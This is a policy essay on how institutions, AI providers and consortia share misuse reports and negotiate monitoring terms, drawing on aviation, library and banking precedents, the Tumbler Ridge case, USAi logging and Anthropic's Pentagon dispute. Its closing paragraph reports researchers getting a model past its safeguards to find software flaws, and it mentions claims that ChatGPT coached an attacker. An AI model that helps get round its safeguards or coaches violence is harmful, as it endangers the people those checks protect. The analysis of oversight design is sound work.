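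The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend clear feedback channels with vendors and advise hospitals to settle who is responsible for monitoring when they buy a tool. They do not say that a vendor must hand over its logs after an incident. A hospital should put that requirement in the contract, along with a duty to preserve the relevant logs as soon as a report arrives. Otherwise the vendor may delete them on its ordinary schedule while the hospital is still investigating. When the AI provider operates under zero data retention (ZDR), the hospital or the software vendor has to keep its own log of the text.

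### How pilots and universities came to share reports

Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting system. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about their approach, but United had not shared the warning outside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the programme.

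The FAA generally won't penalize a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within 10 days, although it makes exceptions for crimes, accidents and some repeat offenders. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. It also sends out alerts and a newsletter, so pilots can see that someone reads what they submit.

Patient safety organizations (PSOs) offer hospitals a similar bargain. A 2005 federal law generally keeps the analysis that a hospital prepares for its PSO confidential and out of lawsuits. The law does not protect the patient's original record, so a hospital can send the vendor the facts separately and still keep its own discussion of who made the mistake protected.

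These arrangements would transfer fairly well to clinical errors and to agents that go wrong, where most people meant no harm. They would work less well for deliberate misuse, because a student who wanted to make malware will not report it. Institutions risk losing their access when they report misuse, so a contract that covers good-faith reports would protect them roughly as the FAA's promise protected pilots. Voluntary reports can't measure how common a problem is, because a hospital that sends 40 may be more careful than one that sends two.

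Universities have a second model for reporting incidents, which deals with stolen logins. With federated sign-in, one university account can open services at many other organisations, so a thief who steals one password can attack all of them. AARC, a European project on sign-in for researchers, found that there had been no standard way to contact another organisation's incident team. The shared directories listed contacts for billing and the helpdesk but not for security.

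Sirtfi fills this gap. *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* (2022) sets out what an organisation must declare before it can join:

- It has a security team with the authority to contain an incident, and can suspend a user's access promptly.
- It gives the federation a security contact, which goes into the shared directory next to a tag showing that the organisation takes part.
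- It answers other participants' requests for help, and warns them if an investigation suggests that they are involved.
- It keeps accurate, timestamped records of who did what.
- It respects users' privacy and the *Traffic Light Protocol*, a set of colour labels that show how far the recipient may pass information on.

Version 2 adds a duty to warn others. Under version 1, a university had to answer questions about an incident but did not have to warn anyone unless asked. The change is important because the organisation under attack may not know to ask.

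Sirtfi makes reporting easier because a security officer can look up an address, knows that the other side has promised to reply, and can label the message to keep it off public mailing lists. There is no central authority, and joining requires no outside audit. That keeps the cost low enough for small colleges, but nobody may have checked whether participants do what they promised. Federations don't have to renew an organisation's status, and testing whether its contact replies is optional. The framework doesn't define "timely" or give figures on how quickly participants respond. It is therefore better evidence that many organisations can agree on a common procedure than that the procedure stops attacks.

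AI providers could join such a scheme, or a university could copy its main terms into a contract. The most useful terms would be a named security contact on each side, a promise to reply within a stated time, and a duty to warn. Universities often have to contact large technology companies through a general support form, which is a poor way to report a theft in progress.

### Tumbler Ridge and referrals to the police

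On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. DW reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. The company's systems had flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, an internet policy clinic at the University of Ottawa.

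CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff considered referring the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's account to the police but decided against it. The company's threshold for referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* adds that OpenAI wanted to avoid excessive referrals, partly because an unexpected police visit can be distressing. According to the provincial government, OpenAI did not mention the account at a previously planned meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack. A day later, the company asked for a police contact.

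O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so it could refer someone to police even if they had not discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it were discovered today, and promised a direct contact with Canadian police. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

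O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had probably begun to revise its criteria before the attack. The letter does not mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A provider or institution that lowers its threshold should also review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, at least while it still has the records.

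British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general said that the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). She also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). After media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It wasn't clear whether he meant a bill that his party had already proposed (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

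A school's or employer's own monitoring would probably have found nothing, because the known conversations took place on ChatGPT accounts that, as far as the public record shows, no institution supplied. A school might have added context if someone had asked. Teachers may know whether a person has threatened classmates, has lost a friend or is writing a crime novel, and a counsellor can talk to a worried family without a police visit. An employer may know about a recent dismissal or a threat to a colleague, but few employers have anyone trained to assess such a threat, and some would fire the person instead.

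OpenAI in effect had to choose between banning the account and calling the police. If the same messages had come through a school's gateway, OpenAI could also have sent the user code to the school and asked trained staff to look into it that day. More than seven months passed between the ban and the attack, which was enough time for several conversations, though nobody can know whether they would have changed the outcome.

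Reporting could lead to many wrongful referrals, because real attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million students use monitored services and 10 of them are planning an attack. Reviewers flag eight of the 10, along with one in 2,000 of the other students. If every case goes straight to the police, they visit eight dangerous students and about 500 harmless ones. Now suppose school staff look at each case first, and clear 90% of the harmless students but also one of the eight attackers. The police then visit seven dangerous students and about 50 harmless ones.

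The school's review spares about 450 families a police visit, but it also mistakenly clears one attacker. People will reasonably disagree about that trade-off, particularly after a massacre. But the case of the 13-year-old in Tennessee who spent a night in a cell over a bad joke shows that a wrongful referral can do lasting harm, and students who hear of such cases may stop telling anyone what they are thinking. If a counsellor stays in touch with the students the school clears, the school may discover its mistake in time.

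A sensible rule is to call the police at once if a message suggests danger within hours, even if some facts are missing. Other concerning messages should go the same day to a small team that includes a mental health professional and someone who knows the person who wrote the message. The team should record its reasons, set a date to review the case, and refer it if new information makes the danger more credible. The institution should count unfounded referrals as carefully as well-founded ones.

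### A worked report for a stolen key

In this invented example, a university's security officer finds on a Saturday morning that someone has used a doctoral student's gateway key overnight. The officer cancels the key, phones the student and sends the notice below to the provider.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | First notice, Saturday 7 November, 09:10 UTC; update to follow by noon on Monday |
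| Sharing | Amber under the Traffic Light Protocol: only for people who need it at the provider and its clients |
| Contact | University security desk, with a number that someone answers all weekend |
| Incident | An unknown person used a member's gateway key |
| User code | The code that the provider receives for this member; no name |
| Time | First request 03:12 UTC, last request 05:40 UTC |
| Volume | 4,180 requests, compared with about 40 on a normal day |
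| Source | Two network addresses at a commercial hosting company, neither seen on the gateway before |
| Content | The gateway's filter marked 610 requests as likely phishing emails; nobody has read the text |
| Cause | The student accidentally published the key in a public code repository on Thursday, and confirmed this by phone at 08:15 |
| Action taken | Key cancelled at 07:50; new key issued under the same user code |
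| Requests to the provider | Please do not block the code; keep any records from this period; check for the same pattern at other customers; send a case number |

The request not to block the code comes first because OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier, and the student only made a common mistake. The source addresses may be the most valuable line. The provider receives every request from the university's gateway, so it can't see where the thief connected from unless the university shares that information. If the same addresses appear in reports from four other universities, the provider can warn the remaining ones.

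No AI law requires this report. The theft is not a serious incident under the EU's AI Act or a critical safety incident under California law. If the key had also opened the student's stored chats, the thief could have read personal data, and the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline would apply. If the thief had stolen the student's university password instead of a gateway key, a university in Sirtfi would also have to warn any other participating services the thief appeared to have used.

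The roles would be reversed if the thief had taken the university's own key to the provider. The requests would bypass the gateway and its logs, so only the provider would know what the thief asked and from where. The university would have to replace the key, which could interrupt the service for thousands of people. It would also have to ask the provider for the times, volumes and addresses of the requests. Before an incident happens, the university should find out who at the provider can supply these details on a Saturday.

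## Negotiating terms jointly with other institutions

A university can ask its AI provider for a contact who answers on Saturdays, but a large provider has little reason to change its contract for one customer. It has more reason to do so for a *consortium* of several hundred universities, a group that negotiates one contract for all its members. University libraries have bought journals this way for decades, and their contracts already cover usage data, readers' privacy and misuse.

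### How libraries bargain with publishers

Journal prices rose much faster than inflation for several decades while library budgets stagnated or shrank in real terms, as TU Hamburg Library's *Is DEAL a good deal* (2023) explains. Publishers also sold "Big Deals", which bundle most of a publisher's journals for a single price. A library that no longer wants half of the titles saves little by dropping them. Many contracts barred libraries from disclosing what they paid, so a small college could not find out whether a neighbour had a better offer.

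A consortium's members can all see the price, because they pay under the same contract. They can also start negotiations from a *model licence*, a standard draft that libraries write, instead of the publisher's terms. A publisher that refuses their demands may lose all the members at once.

The University of California's ten campuses carried out this threat against Elsevier, the world's largest scientific publisher. Their 2018 contract cost more than $10.5 million, according to Chavez-Martinez (2019), and Elsevier took a quarter of the system's journals budget. Some researchers also paid Elsevier to make their own articles free to read, so the university was paying twice for the same content. It wanted one contract that covered both reading and publishing without a significant rise in cost. According to the University of California's *UC and Elsevier* (2019), Elsevier's January 2019 offer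 met some of the university's conditions but would have raised the total cost and reduced access to a significant number of journals.

On 28 February 2019 the University of California announced that it would not renew its contract with Elsevier. Elsevier cut off access that July, according to the press coverage listed in the university's *Historical information regarding UC’s negotiations with Elsevier*. The Scientist's *University of California and Elsevier Forge Open-Access Deal* reports that the two sides announced an agreement on 16 March 2021, more than two years after talks began.

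According to the University of California's *Elsevier OA agreement*, readers regained access and got some journals that the university had not subscribed to before. Elsevier takes 15% off its publishing fee for most journals. The libraries pay the first $1,000 of each fee, or all of it if the author has no grant money. The university says this costs less than another subscription contract would have, though its bill may not have fallen. The agreement runs to the end of 2027.

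The university had unusually strong leverage. Its researchers wrote nearly 10% of all US papers, and Elsevier needs authors as well as subscribers. The faculty senate backed the break, and two members of a faculty committee sat on the negotiating team. Readers could also manage without a contract, because most articles from before 2019 stayed available and libraries could get newer ones through interlibrary loan, by finding free copies online or by asking the author.

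Germany's Projekt DEAL negotiates with publishers for almost 900 universities, research institutes and libraries. Its talks with Elsevier failed in 2018. About 200 institutions cancelled their Elsevier contracts, and Elsevier restricted their access from July 2018. DEAL reached agreements with Wiley in 2019 and Springer Nature in 2020, but did not sign with Elsevier until 1 September 2023. According to open-access.network's *Elsevier and DEAL sign open access agreement*, institutions pay €2,550 for each article their researchers publish in most Elsevier journals, and get reading access in return.

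Times Higher Education's *Germany finally seals ‘milestone’ publishing deal with Elsevier* (2023) values the contract at about €35 million a year. ESAC, an initiative that keeps a register of such agreements, puts the estimated cost at about 40% less than German institutions used to pay for subscriptions. But Brembs (2023) argues in *No Evilsevier DEAL* that the real cost will be much higher than the negotiated prices suggest, partly because Elsevier pushes its journals to publish more articles.

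The boycott seems to have hurt Elsevier somewhat more than it hurt readers. Bailey's *No Deal* summarises a study which found that Elsevier's share of articles from DEAL institutions fell, most sharply between 2018 and 2020. German researchers' citations of Elsevier articles fell less, which suggests that they found other ways to read them. But the agreement took five years, and pressure was not its only cause. The consortium told Times Higher Education that Elsevier had also become more receptive to open access and that some of the negotiators had changed.

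DEAL's contracts with publishers depend on its members taking part. Elsevier's fee falls by 2% if the institutions that join produce more than 90% of German articles in its journals, according to the DEAL Consortium. Wiley may end its contract if members who produced more than 15% of the articles under the previous agreement do not join.

### Usage data, tracking and misuse

DEAL and Wiley published their whole contract, the *Publish and Access Agreement* (Wiley and MPDL Services, 2024), so other libraries can copy it. MPDL Services is the company that signs and pays on DEAL's behalf.

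Wiley must give each institution usage totals that follow COUNTER, a standard for counting downloads and other uses. Because publishers count the same way, a library can compare cost per download across them. AI providers have no equivalent standard for safety. If one provider reports "flagged requests" and another reports "policy violations", a university that uses both can't tell which finds more misuse, or how much of what they flag is actual misuse.

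Libraries also try to limit what publishers record about readers. SPARC (2023), a group that campaigns for open access, reported that Elsevier's ScienceDirect platform conflicted with library privacy standards. It asked whether readers' data could end up in the surveillance products of LexisNexis, which has the same parent company. Mittermaier (2024), in *Datenschutz und Datentracking in Verlagsverträgen*, compares the privacy clauses in DEAL's contracts with its three publishers:

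- Elsevier and Wiley may process readers' personal data without consent if the contract or the law requires it, or if they have a "legitimate interest". They may keep full network addresses for as long as the purpose requires.
- Springer Nature may process the data only if "absolutely necessary for the performance of this Agreement", or for security and content protection where it has a legal duty or a legitimate interest. It must delete full network addresses within 48 hours.

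The privacy clauses in the Elsevier and Wiley contracts probably add little protection, because they allow data processing on much the same grounds as European law. *Datenschutz und Datentracking in Verlagsverträgen* concludes that libraries often cannot get more by contract than the law already requires. According to Brembs, nobody monitors or enforces the privacy clauses in the Elsevier contract.

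That contract did at least require the two sides to hold a workshop on privacy. Voegler (2026), in *User data, trust, and scientific publishing*, reports that Elsevier removed Google Analytics cookies and promised a button to reject non-essential ones, though some questions remained open. Voegler is an Elsevier vice-president, so this is the company's account, but it names specific changes. Requiring both sides to meet and examine the details may achieve more than a broadly worded ban.

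Strict privacy terms can also make misuse harder to detect. A publisher that deletes addresses after 48 hours would struggle to connect two bursts of downloading a fortnight apart, like those in JSTOR's case at MIT. An AI consortium that copied Springer Nature's 48-hour limit would make it similarly hard to detect misuse across sessions.

The lawyers for DEAL and the publishers could not agree on whether universities share legal responsibility for how publishers handle readers' data. They agreed to assume that universities do not, and the publishers promised to cover the costs if a court or regulator decides otherwise. The same solution could work for customer-held records, where it may be equally unclear who is responsible for a wrongful alert.

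The misuse clauses are the most useful model for AI. Under the Wiley contract, each institution must "use all reasonable efforts to monitor compliance" with the terms of use, report misuse promptly and help Wiley investigate. In return, the institution is not responsible for misuse it did not consent to, as long as it took reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, tried to stop it and reported it. An institution that finds misuse is therefore in a better legal position if it reports the misuse than if it keeps quiet.

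Wiley normally has to give written notice and allow 30 days to fix a breach before it cuts off access. It can act at once if it considers the breach dangerous to its platform or likely to keep causing damage. That exception would have covered JSTOR's decision to cut off MIT's access, because JSTOR's servers were failing. Wiley must restore access immediately after an institution reports that it has secured a compromised login.

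Thirty days' notice would be far too long if someone were using a model to plan an attack, but the provider can block that user at once and still give the university time before it blocks everyone else. OpenAI usually allows a week before it stops a whole organisation's access.

DEAL can also tell Wiley to suspend a member that keeps breaking its agreement with the consortium, for example by not paying. DEAL is liable for a member's breach only if it caused, knowingly assisted or condoned it. An AI consortium would need both rules so that a careless college could not ignore its duties or end the contract for the other members.

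Some library licences also cover court demands for readers' data. A sample clause from Law Insider, a database of contracts, requires a publisher that must disclose such data to give the library "adequate prior written notice as soon as is practicable". This gives the library or the reader time to object in court. Such a clause would matter more for chatbot conversations, which reveal more than a list of downloads.

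### How banks shaped Anthropic's terms

The most successful group of AI buyers so far is a banking group, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 was a problem for such banks because a bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on sensitive material.

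Help Net Security reports that eight ARC members spent months working with Anthropic on an alternative. They defined who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could examine, and when a person could look. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers in all, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as systemically important worldwide. The resulting Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers store the records and review the alerts themselves, which the security chief of Wells Fargo said was "exactly what we asked for".

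Anthropic announced the system 12 weeks after it introduced the retention rule, whereas the University of California needed two years to reach an agreement with Elsevier, and DEAL needed five. The banks had more money to spend, and OpenAI had presented a rival system two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic also gave up fairly little, since it still uses software to check for misuse.

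According to Anthropic, its customers objected to having Anthropic's employees read their text, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. They did not object to monitoring itself. They have long monitored their own staff for insider risk, and wanted help with monitoring AI agents. This is some evidence against the fear that powerful buyers will negotiate to remove detection.

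But terms that suit a large bank may not suit a small college that has nobody to review alerts. Help Net Security notes that the 100 customers were a self-selected group of large buyers.

Contracts can also stop customers from warning each other. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model to selected partners, who used it to look for security flaws in their own systems. JPMorgan was the only bank among the named launch partners, but smaller banks can use warnings about flaws they could not have found themselves. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic changed its terms to let partners share their findings with community and regional banks outside the programme.

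### SURF and Microsoft Copilot

Dutch universities have gone further than most in assessing an AI product together. In December 2024 their shared IT organisation, SURF, published a privacy assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot with SLM, the office in the Dutch justice ministry that manages technology suppliers for central government. The assessment identified four high risks. Members of a university could use Copilot only if the university allowed it, and SURF advised universities not to, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025). SURF's advice could therefore keep the product out of most of the country's higher education.

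Microsoft answered with a letter to SLM, which Belghmidi, in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*, reproduces. It made four commitments, all due by 4 April 2025:

- It would keep personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except for security or legal reasons.
- It would look for ways to make its replies more usable when people ask for their data, and provide a guide to reading them.
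- It would describe in more detail what service data Copilot collects, why, and for how long.
- It would discuss how customers could assess the accuracy of Copilot's statements about people, and the effect of its filters on personal data.

The promises on retention and documentation are fairly specific, while the one on accuracy commits Microsoft mainly to discussions. Writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft Update*, De Ranitz says the company met its commitments before the deadline, in a way that will benefit all its commercial customers. Companies that took no part in the negotiations would therefore benefit too.

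SURF commissioned a second assessment, which ran to 217 pages. The testers intercepted Copilot's network traffic and found that it reported 208 types of event to Microsoft, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Few colleges could run such an assessment on their own. SURF then dropped its advice against Copilot and recommended caution instead.

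Privacy Company carried out the assessment, and its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rates two of the original four risks as medium. Copilot can still produce false information about people, and Microsoft can still keep diagnostic data for 18 months, a limit it had offered as a concession. Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026), written for Microsoft, reports that another reassessment in May 2026 changed neither the advice nor the two medium ratings.

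The Dutch buyers also pressed Microsoft about its safety filters. IBD (2025), the security service for Dutch municipalities, passed on the concern that the filters might block too much on topics controversial elsewhere. Privacy Company cited the lack of options to disable or adjust the filters as one reason for the medium ratings. These concerns are fair, because a filter can make an answer misleading by removing part of it, and nobody outside Microsoft can check how often this happens. SURF asked universities to send it copies of complaints about incorrect filtering, which should produce some evidence.

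Still, letting an institution disable a filter can remove someone else's protection. One of the filters in dispute stops Copilot from evaluating employees based on their workplace messages. Kimmijser writes that Microsoft introduced it in dialogue with works councils. If an employer could turn it off, its staff would lose a safeguard that their representatives had helped to obtain. A consortium negotiates for institutions, and their interests can differ from those of their staff and students.

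Universities have barely begun to use joint purchasing for safety. In 2024 VU Amsterdam said that it could not afford the Copilot licence it was considering, and that it was working through SURF to clarify the privacy and security terms. In its commitments to the Dutch buyers, Microsoft did not promise to warn a university about misuse or give it time to respond. The University of California could now ask for such terms, since it is buying ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty.

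### Where the comparison with journals fails

Each article normally appears in only one journal, so a library that cancels a subscription loses articles it can't buy elsewhere. The University of California blamed high subscription prices on this lack of competition. AI models are much easier to replace. *Strip Out the University and This Is a Template* (Lane, 2026) describes how UC Irvine's gateway gives each connection to a provider its own campus name, so the university can switch companies without anyone rewriting an application. It has worked through at least nine models from five companies. Some banks are also looking at other providers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, from the trade publication Risk.net.

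A consortium can therefore threaten to leave an AI provider without asking its members to accept inadequate substitutes for years. Copying the length and structure of DEAL's contracts would weaken that threat. DEAL promised Wiley non-refundable minimum payments of €30 million over three years. A similar promise might win a discount from an AI provider, but the consortium could no longer leave cheaply if a better model appeared a month later.

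Universities also have less to offer an AI provider than they have to offer a publisher. Their researchers write the articles that Elsevier sells, whereas universities are mostly customers of OpenAI or Anthropic. And they have few alternatives if they need a restricted biology model that only one or two companies offer.

Easy switching between providers could also reduce safety, because universities may choose the provider that monitors least. Buyers get most of the benefit of lower prices and better privacy, while much of the benefit of detecting misuse goes to people outside the institution.

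Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 universities could each prevent $100,000 of harm a year by spending $30,000 on better monitoring. Of the harm prevented, $80,000 would have fallen on outsiders and $20,000 on universities in the group, for example when a thief uses one university's stolen login to attack another. If that $20,000 were spread evenly, the university paying for the monitoring would save only $200 itself, so it would refuse if it were negotiating alone. A consortium would count the full $20,000, but this is still less than the monitoring costs. It should therefore also refuse if it cares only about its members, even though the monitoring would save society a net $70,000 per university.

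Joint negotiation solves part of the problem, because members of a consortium take account of harm to each other. It works best for stolen credentials and clinical errors, where universities, hospitals and their patients suffer most of the damage. It works worst for biological weapons and cyberattacks on outsiders, where a strong consortium could do more harm than a weak one because it is more likely to get the lighter monitoring it asks for.

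The cases so far give this worry only limited support. The Dutch buyers asked for more control over filters, and the banks removed Anthropic's reviewers but kept the automated detection. Nobody has yet published a contract in which a consortium bargained for more monitoring than the provider wanted.

### Paying for shared reviewers

A consortium can also pay for safety work that its members could not afford alone. If 100 small colleges each have 30,000 conversations with AI a month, together they have as many as the large institution in the earlier example. A shared team would therefore receive the same 84 alerts a month, 24 of them real. It would see a real case on most working days, while a team at a single college would see one every four months.

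Reading so few alerts takes little time, so most of the cost would come from having someone available at night and at weekends. Four specialists could share that duty and spend the rest of their time on planted tests, incident reports and changes in providers' terms. At €100,000 each, they would cost each college €4,000 a year. The total is little more than 1% of what German institutions pay Elsevier. The consortium could collect the money with its ordinary fees, since DEAL's operating company already collects its members' payments.

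Shared reviewers would know less about each user than the user's own college does, and some students will dislike having another organisation read their messages. The reviewers should therefore identify users only by code, and read messages only under the rules the college has set for its own staff. They could judge whether a request looks dangerous, and the college could then find out who sent it and talk to them.

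A consortium could still keep its savings and hire nobody. A provider can prevent this by agreeing to withdraw its own reviewers only if the consortium has trained people to replace them. This would give colleges a practical reason to pay, and seems better than giving every customer the terms the banks obtained. However, a provider that insists on this condition may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

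### Clauses a consortium could seek

1. The provider blocks one user's code before it restricts the whole institution. Before suspending everyone, it gives written notice and at least seven days to fix the problem, unless delay would risk serious harm. Otherwise one student could cost thousands of people a tool they rely on.
2. Each warning includes the user code, the times of the requests, the type of suspected misuse and a contact who replies within one working day, or within four hours if someone has stolen a key. An institution can't investigate a warning that says only that somebody broke a policy.
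3. A prompt report in good faith does not count against the institution's access. Without this rule, the institutions that look hardest for misuse run the greatest risk of losing service.
4. Every provider reports the same figures each quarter, including alerts by category, the share that turned out to be real and the time taken to respond. Members can then compare providers and plan their staffing.
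5. Members may decide who reads flagged text, but may not switch off automated detection of severe misuse. The provider's own reviewers withdraw only when the consortium has named trained replacements. This protects outsiders, who have no part in the negotiations.
6. The provider uses monitoring data only for safety, deletes it on a fixed schedule and, where the law allows, warns the institution before handing any of it to a court. Members will accept monitoring more readily if the data can't serve another purpose.
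7. Members may share attack patterns and lessons with any other institution, without personal details. A thief who succeeds at one university will probably try the same method at the next.
8. The terms cover new models automatically, and the provider gives 60 days' notice of any change to data retention. A contract that listed today's models would soon be out of date.
9. The consortium may test the monitoring each year with planted cases, and may publish both the results and the contract. Members could then see whether the provider keeps its promises, and institutions outside the group could ask for the same terms.

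## Checking an institution that is itself the risk

A contract can require a provider to send a university better warnings, but it can't make the university act on a warning about its own president. Delegated oversight relies on the institution to investigate honestly. It usually does so when someone has stolen a student's key, because the institution also wants the thief stopped. It is much less likely to do so when the person misusing the model is powerful, or when its own leaders have chosen a use that the provider forbids.

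### Alerts about powerful people

Suppose a hospital's star surgeon asks the clinical assistant for the medical records of a nurse who has complained about him. The software raises an alert, which has to pass from a privacy analyst to a manager, then to the medical director, and finally to the chief executive. If each of the first three people passes on 95% of alerts about junior doctors, 86% reach the chief executive. If each passes on only 70% of alerts about the surgeon, 34% do. Someone can fail to pass on an alert without lying, just by accepting a plausible excuse, such as that the surgeon was helping with the nurse's treatment.

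The hospital can shorten the chain by also sending every alert about senior staff straight to its board's audit committee. That leaves one decision instead of three, though the board may want to keep the surgeon too.

An institution's leaders can also misuse AI on its behalf. A university's management could ask a model to search staff messages for union organisers, and the university's administrators might hold the only log of the request. In Kingsland, Georgia, the city manager's ChatGPT prompts became public only through a news outlet's records request.

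Customer-held records make it easier to bury an alert, though OpenAI still learns its category and severity and can ask why nothing has happened.

Some institutions may openly refuse the provider's limits. A college that did so would probably just lose its contract, but a national government can buy from a rival, change the law or penalise the supplier.

### Who checks the agencies on USAi

The US government buys AI models, supplies them to its own agencies, and regulates the companies that make them. USAi, the shared platform that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for other agencies, shows how the government divides the work of checking.

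GSA's privacy policy for the trial makes each agency responsible for its own users' prompts and responses. GSA monitors the platform for security incidents and prohibited uses, but it does not own or manage the agencies' data. The policy doesn't cover what GSA would do if an agency's own leaders had approved a prohibited use.

GSA is also a customer of its own platform, and its June 2026 assessment of that use is more detailed. GSA keeps raw prompts and responses for 30 days, and redacted copies for analytics and product improvement with no stated time limit. A committee approves each type of use, a security centre receives automatic alerts about unusual activity, and employees cannot opt out of logging. These controls would probably catch a careless employee or a stolen account. But the committee and the security centre are both part of GSA, and the three officials who signed the assessment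 also work for it.

The assessment also limits what employees can find out. The Privacy Act generally lets people see and correct federal records that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier. GSA says it doesn't regularly retrieve USAi data that way, so it has published no notice of a records system for USAi. Yet it can produce reports on a named person's usage, feedback and troubleshooting logs. Both statements may be true if such reports are rare, but an employee has no way to check whether they are.

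| Who | What they can inspect | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's administrators | Their own agency's prompts and responses | The platform deletes the logs after a limited time; the administrators answer to the agency's head |
| GSA staff | Users' names and email addresses, and more where their duties require it | GSA leaves the review of each agency's use to that agency |
| The companies that made the models | No prompts or responses, under the trial policy | They cannot check whether an agency keeps to their usage policies |
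| The agency's inspector general | Logs and documents that the agency still has | The text may be gone; the president or the agency's head may be able to remove the inspector |
| The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress | The same | It can recommend changes but not order them |
| The public | Privacy assessments, and records that agencies release on request | Agencies can release only what they have kept |

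Under the privacy policy, the logs may support oversight by bodies such as inspectors general and GAO. So outsiders can inspect the records, but only if they ask before the platform deletes them.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, is an example of why the timing matters. FHFA planned to use USAi in a programme that bars people suspected of mortgage misconduct from doing business with the companies the agency regulates. The model would summarise case files, pick out relevant facts and help draft the suspension papers. A final suspension order is public and may include the person's name and any criminal convictions.

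Under FHFA's agreement, GSA would delete all of the agency's raw usage logs within 30 days of the end of the trial, and no later than July 2026. FHFA would keep the finished documents on its own network. If an official had told the model to leave out everything in the suspect's favour, an inspector who opened the case in September could read the memo but would have little evidence of the instruction, because the logs would have been deleted. Nothing suggests that anyone at FHFA did this, but an agency that uses AI to prepare a decision against a named person should keep the prompts for as long as that person can appeal.

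In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, says the agency owes the public "some transparency" about whether USAi is working. Publishing usage figures would help taxpayers judge the programme but would not help the person in the mortgage case.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A provider that cannot see a government's prompts may try to set limits in the contract instead. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products could endanger the systems that depend on them. In June 2026, parts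 of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute, Nextgov/FCW reported.

The government issued two parallel designations under different laws, and courts reached opposite results on them. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November and the designation it upheld remained in force.

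The argument for the government is mainly about who should decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrict what the armed forces do, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a company can alter or withdraw a model, it could in effect veto a lawful operation, possibly one already under way. And if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to check several companies' rules before acting.

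The argument for Anthropic is that a supplier may choose what it sells and on what terms, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The company may also know better than the customer how often its model makes mistakes, which matters a great deal if a weapon selects its own targets. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit on surveillance than it sounds, because the law may let an agency collect far more information than its staff could read, and a model can read all of it.

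Democratic control is a good reason for the government to reject Anthropic's terms and buy another model, but a weaker reason to penalise the company, since a supplier without a contract can't veto anything. The government could reply that Claude might still reach it inside other contractors' products, a problem that supply-chain rules exist to solve. A model's maker could also change the model's behaviour in an update, though a contract could deal with much of that risk by fixing the version and requiring notice of any change.

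Anthropic would have struggled to enforce the limits it sought, even if the Pentagon had agreed to them. On a closed military network, it might not see any prompts, just as model companies on USAi don't, and would then have to rely on the Pentagon to report its own breaches.

### The order against foreign nationals' access

While this dispute continued, the government also used its regulatory power over Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the administration.

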